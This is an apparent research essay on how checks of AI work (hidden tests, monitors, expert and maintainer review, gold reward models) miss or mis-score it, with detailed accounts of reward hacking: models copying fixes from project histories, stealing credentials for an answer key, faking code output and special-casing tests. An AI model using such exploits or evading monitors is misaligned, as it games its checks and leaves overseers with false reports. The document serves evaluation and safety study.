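# Outcome checks of rising cost and accuracy, and whether any of them is final

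## Why every check of an AI system's work is a stand-in

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. Developers use this method to make language models better at mathematics and writing software. For software, the reward usually comes from tests, which are short programs that run the system's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones.

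Developers want working software, and passing tests is only a proxy for it, meaning a measurable quantity they use in place of what they care about. Proxies are common outside computing too. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth mentions test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

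Neth gives an example in which the value of a situation is $x + y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty, and resources are limited so that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximises $x$ alone. All the resources go to happiness, and the situation ends near $x = 4.25$, $y = 0$. This is worse than starting at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), with a total of 4. Whether maximising a proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected features can fall.

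AI developers encounter this problem as reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the reward itself is at fault. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts an early case in which a boat in a racing game sped in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. Sometimes the reward is reasonable but the environment is flawed, as when a simulated body used a bug in the simulator to move without learning to walk. An exploit is any way of scoring well on a check without doing what its designers wanted to reward.

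The stakes are higher now than in the boat example. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security exercises, the model stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, yet ordinary behavioural evaluations gave little sign of a problem.

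### What happens after a patch

When developers penalise an exploit, the system often moves to another that the check does not catch. This is called exploit migration.

Alibaba's Qwen team ran into this while training a coding model on real bug fixes from GitHub. A project's history could contain the fix the model had to write, so the team removed the links and labels that led to it. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the model later began reconnecting projects to GitHub, or downloading fresh copies, to find the fix. The team then blocked any command that combined a project link with a network tool, inspected transcripts by hand, and judged that the hacking had effectively stopped.

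Within months, *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also from the Qwen team, reported the problem again. Even in cleaned-up environments, a model looked for the published solution in about 4% of attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, against 60% overall. The team added a monitor that checks the whole transcript of each attempt and penalises suspicious information-gathering. They kept adding patterns to it because they expected new shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

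Those are large improvements, but both figures depend on what the monitor classifies as hacking. An exploit outside its list of patterns would count as clean, and training had pushed the model away from the behaviour the monitor could recognise. A second model kept searching successful transcripts for new shortcuts, which makes it less likely that much hacking went undetected, but that search is also an imperfect check.

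Patching one exploit often leads to another. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary attacked rubrics, the lists of criteria by which a model grades answers, and found a new exploit after the first patch in 247 of 293 cases. Repeated patching still helped, reducing the exploits' average lead over honest answers from 0.43 to 0.01. Patching was less successful in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), where loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds, and later exploits often kept the old mechanism while satisfying the wording of the patch. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, a flat penalty for hacking let true performance recover and keep improving. The experimenters had access to the true reward, so they could tell hacking from honest work, which may explain much of the difference.

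Most developers have no such access, so they look for evidence outside the reward. An outcome check is any procedure that judges whether a finished piece of work is good, and it is most informative when it played no part in training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests that exercise each feature alone, then scored them on hidden tests that combine the features as a user would. Every leading agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. Scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap was wider for smaller models.

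### Four rungs

A ladder of checks is a series of outcome checks on the same work, ordered by cost and supposed fidelity, and each check is a rung. A check's fidelity is how closely its verdicts match what one cares about, for a stated question and range of work.

Hidden tests are usually the least expensive and least accurate outcome check. They take a little computing time per solution, and they miss anything nobody wrote a test for, such as whether other programmers can maintain the code. There can also be too few of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered models' pass rates by as much as 19 to 29%.

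A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Experimenters treat a gold reward model's scores as the truth and use them to judge systems trained on weaker reward models. A gold reward model can score huge numbers of answers for only the cost of computing, but it misses any preferences that the human raters never expressed or that the network failed to learn.

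Expert panels take hours of skilled labour per batch of work. Experts can notice a fault that nobody anticipated, which a fixed test cannot do, but they miss faults that do not become apparent in the time they have, and they disagree with one another.

Real-world outcomes come closest to what people want, but they take the longest to arrive, and users suffer the failures. The evidence is also sparse and hard to interpret. The Qwen team examined engineers' replies to a coding assistant, excluding opening requests, and found 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. A language model classified the replies, so even this check relied on a cheaper kind.

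A more expensive check can be less accurate than a cheaper one. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a simple rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model checker, which costs more to run, rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

### The regress argument

If every rung is a proxy, what vouches for any of them? The regress of proxies turns this worry into an argument:

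1. Nobody can measure directly whether a piece of work is what people want. Every outcome check measures a proxy.
2. A proxy's verdicts can differ from what people want, and the verdicts alone do not show where.
3. So a verdict deserves trust only if someone has independent reason to think that the check has high fidelity on work of that sort.
4. The only way to get such a reason is to compare the check with a better outcome check.
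5. The better check is an outcome check too, so steps 1 to 3 apply to it.
6. Therefore every check needs another above it, without end. Every real experiment stops somewhere, so no experiment's result deserves trust.

*The Verification Horizon* asserts the first premise outright and cites Rice's theorem in support. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This is weaker support than it may seem, because someone can still prove that a particular program behaves correctly.

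The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest to doubt. Someone might trust a check because they understand how it works, or because it agrees with other checks that fail for different reasons. Philosophers have developed several replies along these lines. The Qwen team's practice doesn't fit the premise either. They used a language-model judge to find tests that did not match their task descriptions, and elsewhere they used tests as an approximate truth for grading a language-model judge, so neither check ranks above the other. The conclusion also treats trust as all or nothing, when a check might deserve enough trust for one decision but not for another.

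### Noise, bias and exploitable error

How much damage an imperfect check does depends on what its errors are like, often more than on how many there are. A false positive is a check's acceptance of bad work, and a false negative is its rejection of good work. Let $r^*$ be 1 for good work and 0 for bad work, let $\tilde r$ be the check's verdict, and let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the rates of false positives and false negatives. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the work is good, the average verdict is

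$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*.$$

Suppose a check makes random errors, passing 20% of bad work and failing 20% of good work. Bad work then earns 0.2 on average and good work earns 0.8. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but good work still earns more, so the system learns in the right direction, only more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. The model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

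Constant bias is a fixed kind of error on certain items, which the system cannot steer towards. For example, some programming tasks have tests so lax that wrong programs pass. In another surveyed study, such tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests, and the extra false passes did not increase over 800 training steps. This bias misleads anyone who reads the score as an absolute level, but it matters less when comparing two systems on the same tasks, provided it affects both alike.

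A system can exploit a checker's error when the error is triggered by something the system can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums of long decimals, for which the right answers were always known, and planted faults in the checker. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker also accepted answers that were merely close, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model ended at 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. That model had learned to write imitation Python code and make up the output.

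The check's error rate grows because the training algorithm samples several answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers contains a trigger that always earns a reward of 1, and that the remaining answers earn 1 a fraction $q$ of the time. The average reward is $p + (1-p)q$, so an answer with the trigger beats the average by $(1-p)(1-q)$. That margin stays above zero until every answer has the trigger or the other answers always earn 1, so each round of training makes the trigger more common and raises the error rate. Random noise isn't tied to any feature of the answers, so training doesn't amplify it. A bias that raises the reward of every answer to a question equally disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average.

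The sum is a simplification, because training can reinforce a trigger only if the system sometimes produces it. In the same experiments, rare phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers faded away. The checker's error rate before training also poorly predicted how much harm it would do. When the experimenters halved the range of near-misses that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the true answer, it began with fewer errors but did more harm. Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across their survey, but warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

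An outcome check that stays out of training escapes this pressure only in part. The check and the reward may tend to be wrong on the same items, and then an exploit of one passes the other. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, hid some of the tests for 154 hard programming problems. In three cases a coding agent's shortcut passed the hidden tests as well as the visible ones, because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. Experimenters can also bring the pressure back. If they run training twenty times and keep the run with the best hidden-test score, they have optimised against the hidden tests.

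### An invented example

In an invented case, a company finds that its coding agent special-cases tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The company adds a monitor that flags special-casing and subtracts from the reward for flagged solutions. During training, the share of solutions flagged falls from 30% to 2%. The company then takes 1,000 finished solutions and applies two checks that training never used. Of these solutions, 8% fail hidden tests, and expert reviewers reject 20%.

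| Evidence | What someone with only this evidence would conclude | Why that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor: flags fell from 30% to 2% | The penalty worked and special-casing is nearly gone | The agent may have moved to exploits that the monitor misses |
| Hidden tests: 8% fail | The agent is good, with some faults left | Some failures may be honest bugs, and some bad solutions may pass |
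| Reviewers: 20% rejected | One solution in five is unfit to use | Reviewers may object to style, or miss faults that only appear when the code runs |

At most 20 of the 80 solutions that failed the hidden tests were flagged, so at least 60 failed without a flag. Those could be migrated exploits or ordinary mistakes, since Gabor and colleagues found honest solutions that failed a hidden test because they missed an edge case. At least 120 of the 200 solutions that reviewers rejected had passed every hidden test. Together, the three checks caught between 200 and 300 solutions, depending on how many were caught by more than one check.

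To tell whether the penalty helped, the company still needs hidden-test and reviewer results from before the penalty, and someone has to read the 60 unflagged failures. For the separate decision of whether to ship the code, the reviewers' 20% is probably the most useful number, unless a month of real use shows that they were rejecting code that works. The company could pay for that month, and then for a longer trial. How many checks does an experiment like this need before another one isn't worth its cost, and can anyone be confident in the answer if no check is final?

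## Coding tests judged by engineers and maintainers

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and it has an unusually complete series of checks. Its tasks come from real bug reports on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, and hidden tests grade the answers. Between 2024 and 2026, engineers reviewed those tests, researchers wrote stronger ones, and the people who run some of the projects reviewed code that had passed.

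### How the tests grade a patch

Programmers on GitHub call a bug report or feature request an issue. A developer answers it with a pull request, a proposed code change that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers then merge the change or send it back. SWE-bench, released in 2023, pairs issues with merged pull requests from 12 Python projects. An AI agent gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change, or patch. It doesn't see the tests or the human fix, which researchers call the gold patch.

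OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests used to grade an agent's code. The first set fails on the old code and passes after the gold patch is applied, so it checks whether the agent fixed the problem. The second set passes both before and after the gold patch, so it checks whether the agent broke anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

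Running the developers' tests is cheap and repeatable, but they wrote those tests to check one particular fix that they could see (the "gold patch"), whereas SWE-bench uses them to judge any fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the benchmark's errors to this mismatch. The tests may reject an equally good fix because it lacks some detail of the gold patch, or accept a bad fix because they omit the inputs on which it fails.

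### Three experts per problem

In 2024 OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could do software work on their own, and found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the issue described a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

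OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any problem that received a 2 or 3 from even one annotator. Annotators flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting other faults, the screen removed 68.3%, which left about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could and drew the rest at random from the remaining problems to make the 500-problem SWE-bench Verified.

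GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the screening did more than remove hard problems.

Discarding a problem on one vote must have removed some good ones, and OpenAI accepted that. A less obvious weakness is that the screen protected mainly against false negatives, because both rating questions were about good work that the tests would reject. Annotators could mention in a free-text field that a test was easy to game, but they did not rate whether the tests would let a wrong patch through.

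### OpenAI's second look

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's reasoning model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

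They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one implementation. In 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for things the description didn't specify. The other 7 had assorted faults.

The problem labelled pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint checks Python code, and part of it, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes with which a programmer declares that a variable holds, say, a string, and asked for the diagram to show `a : String`. The gold patch does this with a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. Suppose an agent writes the same logic but calls its helper `read_type_hint`. Pyreverse now draws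 the right diagram, but the test file stops with an import error because `get_annotation` doesn't exist. The agent fails because none of the tests in the file can run to check its diagram.

The wide example, sympy-18199, comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $p$ divides $a$, then $x = 0$ is a solution, and the issue complains that the function misses it. In the issue's example, $a = 17 \times 17$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$. Both $0^5$ and $289$ are multiples of 17, so the function should return 0. An agent can add that case with a short check. The human pull request, however, fixed three issues at once, and among other things made the function work when the modulus is a composite number such as 15. The tests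 cover all three issues and the task description only one. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the bug they had been shown and then failed on the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them, not all of SWE-bench Verified. A strong model can keep failing a problem because its tests reject good patches, so flawed problems were more likely to be picked. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. They say the sample shows how tests go wrong, but that a representative sample would be needed to show how often.

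If the other 362 problems were all sound, the error rate for the full benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The real rate is probably higher, since the audit didn't cover those 362, but well below 59.4%, since o3 solved them reliably and their tests can't have required anything very hard to guess. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The lower bound from OpenAI's audit is above that range, though the two organisations may have counted different things as errors.

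In the 2024 expert review, three annotators passed each of the 82 problems, though any one of them could have vetoed it. The 2026 audit had more reviewers, and unlike the first group, they knew from the start that a capable model had repeatedly failed these problems.

OpenAI also complained of contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems and their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. When a problem has a narrow test, a pass may be better evidence that the model remembers the solution than that it can program well. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench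 Pro.

### The replacement

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public, taken from project histories in much the same way. One day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was lenient tests. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another task came from a project whose code wrongly treated "is not one of" as "is one of". The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so "is not one of" should have returned true, but the test required false, and an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

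OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents explored each project's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed a judgement before looking at the pipeline's analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made five months earlier. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recheck them.

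Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two. The same article reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models were copying the solution from the project's history. The Qwen team repeatedly encountered the same exploit in training.

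The two reviews broadly agree, but neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and overly lenient tests produce few of those, so it would tend to miss the fault that the LessWrong audit found most often in its random sample. Even among the flagged tasks, the engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%. So 30% may well be too low an estimate of the share of tasks with any fault.

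### Patches that pass and are wrong

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches from three coding agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified's grading, which runs only part of each project's test suite. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then automatically generated new inputs to compare each patch with the gold patch, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently on some input.

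A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be right. Wu and colleagues found that, of 877 patches, 68 failed the full test suite and 260 behaved differently from the gold patch. They inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. For the other 51, careful reading did not settle what the software should do on the disputed input.

Yu and colleagues tried to build tests that would catch more wrong patches. They had a language model write tests for code near the gold patch that the existing tests never ran. Then they had it write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. The original test for one Django task had missed 25 wrong patches. The code had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text, but the test tried only passwords that were already text, so patches could pass without converting other passwords.

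The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents that had passed the weaker tests. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank, so the weaker tests had inflated some agents' scores more than others.

But the stronger tests at first had the same weakness as the old ones. For 53 of the 500 problems, they required peculiarities of the gold patch, and Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove them. Without those 53 problems, there are still 1,683 rejected patches, so most of the result doesn't depend on the repairs. Two of the researchers also read 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. This is reasonable support for the new tests, though it comes from the people who built them.

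### Maintainers as judges

A project may not want a patch even if its code is correct. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which it recruited four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx and one was from the testing tool pytest. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. Five models had written them, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

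METR mixed 47 gold patches in with the agents' patches and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each one. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or asked for changes and gave a main reason. METR told them to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. A maintainer's rejection is therefore weak evidence against any single patch. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

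After the adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or about 33% with the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

The adjusted gap depends heavily on the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 gold patches. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 55% and 81%, and the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. Some maintainers may have recognised the gold patches, which were already part of their projects. If so, 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller than 24 points.

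Much of the noise seems to come from borderline decisions. The maintainers rated about 85% of the gold patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR used that milder standard instead of a merge decision, the models still scored roughly half what they scored on the tests. Individual strictness probably matters too. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so the reviewer's strictness can't be separated from the project's. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers gave five independent judgements on each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

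Only part of the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments comes from errors in the tests. Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so they were false positives by the tests' own standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to check.

METR lists several limits. The maintainers couldn't consult automated test runs during review, as they normally would, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests. The agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. It also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when it counted only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points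 with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to rely on.

The models are also old by now. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, grades newer models on other tasks, using criteria written by open-source maintainers. A solution that misses an essential criterion scores zero. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This score can't be compared with METR's figures, because the tasks and scoring differ and Cognition has a competing product, but it does suggest that maintainers' standards are still hard to meet on demanding work.

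### Can the tests be too strict and too lax at once?

The audits mostly found tests that fail good work, while METR found tests that pass work maintainers wouldn't accept. The findings differ partly because the auditors and METR looked in different places.

| Evidence | Work examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 often failed | Flawed tests or descriptions on 82 |
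| OpenAI on SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by a filter, out of 731 | 200 broken (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 patches that passed | 2,184 failed stronger tests |
| METR | 265 AI patches that passed | Roughly half not mergeable, after adjustment |

Studies of hard-to-solve problems mostly find false negatives, which are correct patches that fail the tests, while studies of successful patches can find only false positives, which are incorrect patches that pass. Both errors can be common in the same benchmark. They may partly cancel in the overall score, but that doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular patch is good.

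METR also briefly checked whether the tests rejected patches that the maintainers would accept. It looked at the 31 patches that had failed the tests, which covered 27 issues, and found such a patch on only one issue (3.7%). METR used this result to justify counting every failed patch as unmergeable. The result looks hard to reconcile with an audit that found flawed tests on 59.4% of problems that a model often failed.

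However, the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct patch, and METR counted issues where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer wanted. An agent can face an unfair test and also write bad code, and maintainers accepted only about 40% of the AI patches that passed. Suppose that 16 of METR's 27 issues (59.4%) had flawed tests, that every failed patch on those 16 was functionally correct, and that maintainers accepted 40% of those patches. METR should then have found about six wrongly rejected patches, and finding one or none would have been very unlikely. So at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Most likely, many of the failed patches were bad, or METR's issues had fewer flawed tests than OpenAI's. The second may be because OpenAI had selected problems for persistent failure, and because METR's three projects include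 neither pylint nor SymPy.

The sample is also tiny, and METR drew it from a pilot and a later check rather than at random. One case in 27 is statistically compatible with maintainers wanting up to about 19% of the patches that METR counted as failures, which would shrink the adjusted gap from 24 points to about 12. The estimate is too weak to show that false negatives are rare, but METR's main finding holds even on a fairly pessimistic reading of it. Asking maintainers to review failed patches on OpenAI's 82 flawed problems would be a much better test.

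### Detecting exploits

Most of the wrong patches above were probably unintentional. Catching deliberate shortcuts is a separate task. Gabor and colleagues still offer the most useful comparison of methods for it, because they applied hidden tests, language-model judges and a detector of edited test files to the same runs, and had humans review what these methods flagged.

The hidden tests identified reward hacks less reliably than one might expect. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics (partial methods that happen to work on many test cases), and four were honest programs, three of which were too slow. Hidden tests also missed some hacks, because an agent sometimes hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, which looks like an ordinary failure. The file-edit detector was also imperfect, because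 Google's Gemini several times deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

The model judges read the problem and the final code. On 308 submissions with 12 confirmed cases of hacking, GPT-5 missed two and raised three false alarms. Both misses were on a problem with an incorrect test case, where it was debatable what counted as hacking. Adding hidden tests to the judge barely improved the results. Twelve cases are too few to rank the better judges. Human reviewers also examined only 27 problems in full, nearly all because a detector had flagged them. They spot-checked others, but a hack that every detector missed would most likely have been recorded as legitimate.

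In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered tests to contradict the task, so any agent that passed must have cheated. Model judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on self-contained contest problems but only 42–50% on SWE-bench tasks, where an agent can spread its changes over many files. In *Truthgate* (2026), which also uses impossible tasks, a model judge caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, while a rule-based detector found only 45% of the cheats. But the cheats were all obvious, and the judge did just as well when given only the agent's final report. It might do worse with an agent that had learned not to mention its cheating.

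Even 5 false alarms in 202 is a lot when cheating is rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, a judge with those error rates flags those 10 and about 25 honest runs, so someone still has to read the flagged runs.

Reviewers may disagree about the same work. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, had nine model judges vote on 786 tasks. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements were mainly about whether an agent may read the source code of other software that the program depends on, when a copy is already on the agent's machine. The vote on one such case was five to four. More careful reading wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about the rule.

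Results from the Qwen team's transcript monitor give a rough idea of how much the tests on SWE-bench Verified can miss. *The Verification Horizon* reports that when the model was trained without the monitor, 77.8% of its runs on the benchmark passed the tests, and more than half of those passing runs triggered the monitor. If an agent copies the gold patch, the hidden tests will pass it and a maintainer who sees only the code has no reason to object, so detecting the copying requires a record of how the agent worked.

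## Reward models used as the truth

Many of the tasks people give a language model, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no tests to run. Developers train on these tasks with a reward model, and they can check whether training helped by asking people which answers they prefer. Tracking quality this way through a whole training run is expensive, because each measurement takes many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a gold reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Several later experiments copied the design, and some also checked the gold model against other judges.

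### A model that plays the human

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Gao and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers to the same instruction, and they labelled the answer the gold model scored higher as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model, which researchers call the policy, against each proxy and recorded how the gold score of its answers changed.

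They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The policy doesn't change, but a larger $n$ means stronger selection for a high proxy score. The other way was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy.

To measure the optimisation pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimised policy $\pi$ has moved from the original policy $\pi_0$:

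$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

KL is the average, over the answers $y$ that the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of $y$'s new probability to its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a policy now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 100, KL is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. For best-of-$n$, it is given by the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

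### Curves that rise and fall

The proxy's score kept climbing as optimisation went on, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score $R$, measured from a starting value of zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The formulas were fitted to data, not derived from a theory. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

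The best-of-$n$ peak takes one line of calculus. The slope of $\alpha d - \beta d^2$ is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

Substituting this distance into the formula gives a peak score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (The maximum occurs at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, which a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score.) The same steps give $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for the reinforcement-learning peak.

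Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which are invented values. The gold score then peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, where KL is 4 and $n$ is about 147. It is 0.75 at $d = 1$, or roughly best-of-6, and 0.75 again at $d = 3$, which takes about 22,000 answers per question. So someone who watched only the proxy score could use several thousand times as much computing as best-of-6 needs, see that score rise throughout, and end with answers no better than best-of-6 would have given.

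Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so their peaks came later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so $d$ can't be used to compare the two methods. A KL penalty, a common safeguard, worked no better in this setup than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on training settings.

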